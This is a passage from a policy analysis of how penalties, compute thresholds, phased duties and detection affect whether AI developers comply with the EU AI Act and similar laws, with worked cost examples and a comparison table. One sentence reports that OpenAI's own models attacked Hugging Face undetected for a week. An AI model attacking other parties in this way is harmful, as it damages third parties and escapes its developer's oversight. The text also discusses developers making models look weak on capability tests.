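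Competition had a more direct effect on Anthropic's policy. Anthropic had promised to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, but under its February 2026 revision it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This exception suggests that Anthropic was more worried about falling behind than about a fine. The change might also have been meant to reduce legal risk, since it came less than two months after SB 53 made developers liable for departing from their frameworks. That seems less likely because Anthropic had published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025.

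Weak tests remain a problem even for well-intentioned developers. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models had attacked Hugging Face, and did so only after Hugging Face had made the attack public. A developer that can miss an attack by its own models can also underestimate their capabilities. A larger fine would give it a reason to look harder, but wouldn't supply a test of long-range autonomy, which nobody has yet built.

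## Choosing a penalty and a threshold that hold near the line

A lawmaker who wants a compute threshold to be effective for developers just above it can change the penalty, the threshold or the chance of detection. Each change affects at least one of the amounts a developer compares: A, the profit it loses by staying below the threshold; C, the cost of the duties; and pS, the sanction multiplied by the chance of paying it. For the example developer, whose planned model is 8% over 10^25 FLOP, the earlier estimates were €31,000 for A, €5 million for C and €675,000 for pS. Because A is by far the smallest, the developer trains a slightly smaller model, and a new penalty will rarely change that choice unless C changes too.

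### Penalties

If the fine were €15 million for every 10^25 FLOP above the threshold, with no maximum, a developer 8% over would face €1.2 million, and one at ten times the threshold would face €135 million. This is fairer than a flat fine, and it gives a developer that has already crossed a reason not to go much further. Mookherjee and Png's finding that penalties for minor acts should rise by less than the harm also supports leniency toward small excesses.

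A graded fine can deter a developer just above the threshold, though the usual objection is that it is too small to do so. In the example, grading cuts the expected fine from €675,000 to €54,000, which is still more than the €31,000 gain from crossing. Closer to the threshold, the fine falls in proportion to the excess, while the gain falls with the square of the excess. At 1% over, the developer would risk an expected fine of €6,750 to gain about €500.

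The objection holds for a developer that can't rent enough chips. If its last tokens are worth twice their cost, staying below the threshold costs it about €630,000, and a graded fine won't stop it from crossing. Adding a fixed minimum would help only if the minimum were about €14 million, which is nearly the flat fine. A graded fine also gives developers a reason to dispute every percentage point of the count. If a count of 1.08 × 10^25 could be 5% off in either direction, the fine could be anything from €0.4 million to €2 million.

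ICFG, a European think tank, recommends scaling and prioritising the AI Office's enforcement by compute. That would make p, rather than S, rise with the excess, without changing the maximum fine. But developers just above the threshold would expect even less attention than they get now.

Daily fines make S depend on how long a breach lasts. Since July 2026, the AI Office has been able to impose payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover for continuing infringements, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The power is meant for certain AI systems that the office supervises, and it may not extend to the duties on models. If it did, a company with a turnover of €500 million could owe about €68,000 a day, and the total would match the cost of complying after 73 days.

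Under *Article 75c*, these payments run from a date the office sets in its decision. They would push a developer that has been caught to comply quickly, but wouldn't punish it for the months it went undetected. A daily fine that runs from the start of the breach would cover those months, but it would also penalize a developer that counted honestly and found its mistake a year later, unless the fine ran only from when the developer knew, or should have known, that it had crossed the threshold.

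Turnover-based fines adjust S to the size of the company, but they are weak against a well-funded startup with few sales. If the startup has €10 million in revenue, a 3% fine is €300,000. A 4.5% chance of paying it is an expected loss of €13,500, less than the €31,000 the startup would lose by staying below the threshold. The AI Act avoids this problem by allowing a fine of €15 million whatever the turnover. But a startup that owns only €2 million can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is €90,000. That would deter it from crossing by 8%, but not by 50%, where staying below costs about €0.9 million.

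Higher fines for repeat offences let the authorities be lenient about a first mistake. But they add little deterrence when detection is unlikely, because a developer with a 4.5% chance of being fined for each breach has only a 0.2% chance of being fined for two in a row. Tripling the second fine would raise the developer's total expected fine for the two breaches by less than 5%. The closer scrutiny that follows a first offence probably deters more than the larger fine.

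The law could also set a lower fine for developers that report themselves. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) that offenders will come forward if the fine for self-reporting is slightly below the fine they would otherwise expect. Deterrence stays about the same, and the authorities save the cost of finding them. In the example, a developer with a 4.5% chance of a €15 million fine faces an expected fine of €675,000, so it should prefer to report itself and pay €600,000.

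However, reporting a finished model also means paying €5 million for the duties. On the earlier figures, even waiving the whole fine would persuade the developer to report only if its chance of being caught were above 25%. A leniency rule therefore has to reduce C as well as S, for example by giving the developer a few months to replace the model before the most expensive duties begin. The rule should apply only to developers that report before an inquiry starts and can show that they crossed by accident. Otherwise, some would cross on purpose and report later.

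A developer 8% over the threshold won't expect a regulator to order its model withdrawn, but it would find the threat of a short suspension more believable. A company that earns €40 million a year from its European customers would lose about €1.5 million in two weeks, and it could end the suspension by filing the missing documents. Customers would also lose the service during that time, so even a short suspension is more suitable for a developer that ignores a request than for one that miscounted.

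### Duties that start in steps

Lowering C near the threshold directly shrinks the notch. Lawmakers could begin with cheap duties and add expensive ones at higher levels of compute. Heim and Koessler's advice to use compute as a first filter is consistent with this approach, as is the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

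Several proposals already use more than one threshold. ICFG wants a third, higher tier in the AI Act, with its own compute threshold, for models that pose severe systemic risks. Three of the international agreements compared in *How to Catch a GPU* have one threshold for licensing or monitoring and another, 100 times higher, for prohibition.

To keep the example developer from shrinking its model, the first step must cost less than €31,000. At an assumed €90 an hour, the 333 hours that US officials estimated for a proposed federal reporting rule would cost about €30,000, nearly all of that amount.

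A reporting band that starts below the threshold can remove this cost from the step. If every developer above, say, 5 × 10^24 FLOP had to report its compute, a developer that stopped just below 10^25 would still have to report. To avoid reporting, a developer at 9.9 × 10^24 would have to halve its model's compute, at a cost of about €1.6 million. The band would therefore raise A for anyone trying to avoid all the duties, and the regulator could also see any cluster just below the main threshold. A few developers would still shrink their models to get below 5 × 10^24, but only if they had planned to exceed it by less than about 10%.

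The band would also weaken the incentive to skip safety work to stay under the threshold. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a 2025 industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, warns that companies might skip minor safety changes to keep a model's total below 10^25 FLOP. A developer at 9.9 × 10^24 has only 10^23 FLOP left, so it would have good reason to avoid further safety training if crossing cost €5 million, but much less if it cost €25,000.

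Lower thresholds also cover more developers, and the cost of compliance weighs most on small ones. In *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering* (1985), William Brock and David Evans argued on economic grounds for lighter rules for small firms. Kaplow's *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* (2019) is more cautious, because exempt firms can cause a disproportionate share of the harm and an exemption shifts harmful activity to them. He finds that higher compliance costs do not always justify a larger exemption, and that the incentive to shrink below a threshold can be too weak as well as too strong. A cluster of firms just below the threshold therefore does not prove that the rule is bad.

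For AI models, the answer depends on whether shrinking the model reduces the harm. Cutting the example model's training by 7.5% doesn't make it measurably safer, so society gains almost nothing and the regulator loses oversight of the model. A €20,000 report seems a reasonable price for keeping that oversight, at least for companies that spend millions on a training run.

### Deciding who is covered

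Lawmakers can spare small firms by adding a second condition, such as California's revenue test. This reduces C to almost nothing for a startup, whatever it trains, but it also largely exempts dangerous models made by companies with little revenue.

The cost of training is another possible condition. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, California's SB 1047 began with compute alone and later added a minimum cost of $100 million. At Heim and Koessler's price of $70 million for 10^26 operations, a model would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 operations to reach that minimum. If the price of computing halved, the figure would have risen to about 2.9 × 10^26, so the bill would have covered fewer models every year without anyone amending it.

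Meeting a second metric can also be enough to bring a developer under the rules. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with capability tests to catch the most capable models, and with user numbers to catch the most widely used. A developer that cut its compute slightly would then still be covered if its model was capable or popular enough. But neither measure is available before training, so the developer can't plan around it or prepare for it as easily.

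A rebuttable presumption lowers C for a developer whose model turns out to be harmless. In Europe it lowers it only a little, because most of the testing may be done before the Commission answers. The Commission could lower C further by deciding within a fixed period and postponing the most expensive duties for models barely over the threshold. In its 2025 submission, industry went further and asked for a capability-based alternative to the compute threshold. But Heim and Koessler point out that capability tests are easier to game than a compute count.

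The Commission's discretion to designate models below the threshold makes it less valuable to stay there. If the example developer expected a 10% chance of designation, staying below would cost it about €530,000 on average instead of €31,000. It would still shrink the model to stay below the threshold, because complying costs €5 million. Discretion matters more for a distilled model or one that uses a lot of computation on each answer. *Beyond Training* notes that even the most detailed defence of the EU's threshold leaves enforcement of that computation as an open problem.

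Discretion makes the law less predictable, and Nvidia's losses on its China chips show how expensive that can be. The industry submission accepts compute as the measure for now because it gives legal certainty, though it favors capability tests in principle. Regulators could make their discretion more predictable by publishing how they apply the criteria and letting a developer ask for a ruling before it trains a model. The ruling would have to be provisional, because nobody can be sure what an untrained model will be able to do.

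### Moving the threshold

The AI Act requires the Commission to keep the threshold up to date but, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes, doesn't provide a formula. People who want the threshold changed disagree on the direction. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* puts the doubling time of algorithmic efficiency at 16 months. At that rate, a year from now developers could match today's 10^25 FLOP model with about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, so the threshold would have to fall to keep equally capable models in scope. A lower threshold would also cover many more companies, including small ones.

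The main proposal in Europe is to raise the threshold. The industry submission recommends 10^26 FLOP, and so do Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a study for the Commission's research centre that doesn't represent the Commission's position. Their main reason is the regulator's capacity. They want the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and their forecasts for the number of models above 10^25 FLOP between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff.

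A higher threshold would also reduce avoidance near it. At 10^26, shrinking a model costs ten times as much as at 10^25, so a law-abiding developer would shrink only a model planned at up to about 1.36 times the threshold, compared with 2.25 times at 10^25. But the Commission would no longer be notified automatically of models between 10^25 and 10^26, and would have to find the dangerous ones by other means.

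How the threshold moves also affects what developers do. Erben and colleagues discuss three methods:

- An automatic rule could set the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run. Based on Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, that would be about 5 × 10^25. A leading developer could raise the threshold for everyone by disclosing a huge run, or keep it low for its rivals by saying nothing.
- Reviews at fixed intervals let developers plan, but they could also time their releases and disclosures around each review.
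- A permanent expert body could react faster. Developers would find its decisions harder to predict and might still disclose information selectively to influence them.

Erben and colleagues lean towards the expert body, with reviews twice a year. They also suggest publishing expected ranges in advance, because training takes two to six months and a developer shouldn't learn halfway through that its model is covered. It would be simpler still to judge a model near the threshold by whichever threshold was in force when its training began. Developers would then rush to start training before a reduction, but they could do so only once per change.

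### Raising the chance of detection

Developers can create the most useful evidence before training starts. Erben and colleagues recommend that a developer send an initial notification once it has committed its chips, typically three to four weeks before training, and report again when training ends and when the model is final. The initial notification would include the number and type of chips, the expected utilisation, the planned duration and the method of estimating compute. Keeping these records takes little extra work because the developer needs them anyway.

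*Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, shows that such records are feasible by listing the chips, time and utilisation for individual stages of training. For the larger of its two main models, the compute calculated from measured utilisation was about 2.2 times what a standard assumption of 30% utilisation would have given. Both models are far below the 10^25 threshold, but an underestimate of that size near the threshold would hide a large excess.

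Records alone won't expose a developer that falsifies them. Erben and colleagues want developers to calculate compute from both the hardware and the model's design, but the two results can differ by up to a factor of two even when the developer is honest, so a mismatch can't prove an excess of 8%. The main benefit of keeping records is a dated document that shows what the developer intended. If that document raised the chance of proving a planned breach from 60% to 90%, the example developer's chance of a fine would rise from 4.5% to about 6.8%.

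Independent auditors would make a bigger difference. If an auditor checked every large run and the Commission noticed 90% of planned breaches as a result, the chance of a fine would be 27%, or about 40% if records also improved. At 40%, the expected fine is €6 million, and complying becomes cheaper than breaking the rule even for a developer that can't shrink its model. The regulator could assign and pay the auditors, as in the Gujarat experiment. But few firms can do this work yet, and developers will worry about an auditor that also works for a competitor.

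Random checks need fewer people. If the Commission examined the compute records of one developer in ten, the chance of noticing the example developer's breach would rise from 15% to 23.5%, and its expected fine from €675,000 to about €1.1 million. The Commission could draw its sample from the reports from the band. Erben and colleagues also propose investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. This could reveal a large concealed run or a distilled model, but not an extra 8% of training.

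### Three schemes compared

We now compare what developers planning training runs of 0.99, 1.08 and 10 × 10^25 FLOP would do under three schemes. The first is a flat fine of €15 million. The second is the graded fine described above, €15 million for every 10^25 FLOP over the threshold. The third keeps the flat fine but phases in the duties, with reporting from 5 × 10^24 FLOP, a short set of standard safety tests from 10^25 and the full duties from 3 × 10^25.

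The comparison rests on these assumptions:

- Each developer has a turnover of at most €500 million, hasn't started training and cares only about the average outcome.
- Computing costs €7 million per 10^25 FLOP, and the last token is worth what it costs.
- Reporting costs €20,000, the short tests another €25,000 and the full duties €5 million in total.
- A developer that ignores its duties has a 4.5% chance of a fine at 0.99 or 1.08 × 10^25 and a 60% chance at 10 × 10^25, under every scheme.
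- A fined developer pays the maximum and doesn't have to carry out the duties afterwards.

| Scheme | Planned compute (10^25 FLOP) | Cost of shrinking the model | Cost of complying | Expected fine | What the developer chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fine | 0.99 | Not needed | No extra duties | None | Trains as planned, reports nothing |
| Flat fine | 1.08 | €31,000 | €5 million | €675,000 | Shrinks the model |
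| Flat fine | 10 | About €140 million | €5 million | €9 million | Complies |
| Graded fine | 0.99 | Not needed | No extra duties | None | Trains as planned, reports nothing |
| Graded fine | 1.08 | €31,000 | €5 million | €54,000 | Shrinks the model |
| Graded fine | 10 | About €140 million | €5 million | €81 million | Complies |
| Phased duties | 0.99 | €1.6 million | €20,000 | €675,000 | Trains as planned, reports |
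| Phased duties | 1.08 | €51,000, including reporting | €45,000 | €675,000 | Trains as planned, reports and runs the short tests |
| Phased duties | 10 | About €45 million | €5 million | €9 million | Complies in full |

Replacing the flat fine with a graded one changes none of the developers' choices. Phasing in the duties changes two of them, and the regulator learns about both models near the threshold. The regulator could also use a smaller fine there. When complying costs €45,000, a 4.5% chance of a €1 million fine is just enough to match that cost.

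The difference is greater for a developer that crossed by accident and can't shrink its finished model. At 1.06 × 10^25, it doesn't report under the flat fine, and it has even less reason to under the graded fine, where its expected fine is about €40,000. Under phased duties it reports, because reporting and the short tests together cost only €45,000. The same goes for a developer planning 2 × 10^25, which had the strongest incentive to hide in the earlier calculation.

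The result at 1.08 × 10^25 is fragile, because the developer would shrink its model if the short tests cost €40,000 instead of €25,000. The expensive duties would also still start at a threshold, now 3 × 10^25. By the same formula, a law-abiding developer would shrink any model planned at between 3 × 10^25 and about 5 × 10^25 to just under that threshold, so models would cluster there instead of below the old one.

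Developers of models trained with between 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP would no longer have to do the full evaluation or meet the security requirements that apply to them today. The Commission could designate any model that did alarmingly well on the short tests. But designation would cost the developer almost €5 million, giving it a strong reason to make the model look weak. The Commission would therefore have to repeat some of the tests itself, on models it picked at random.
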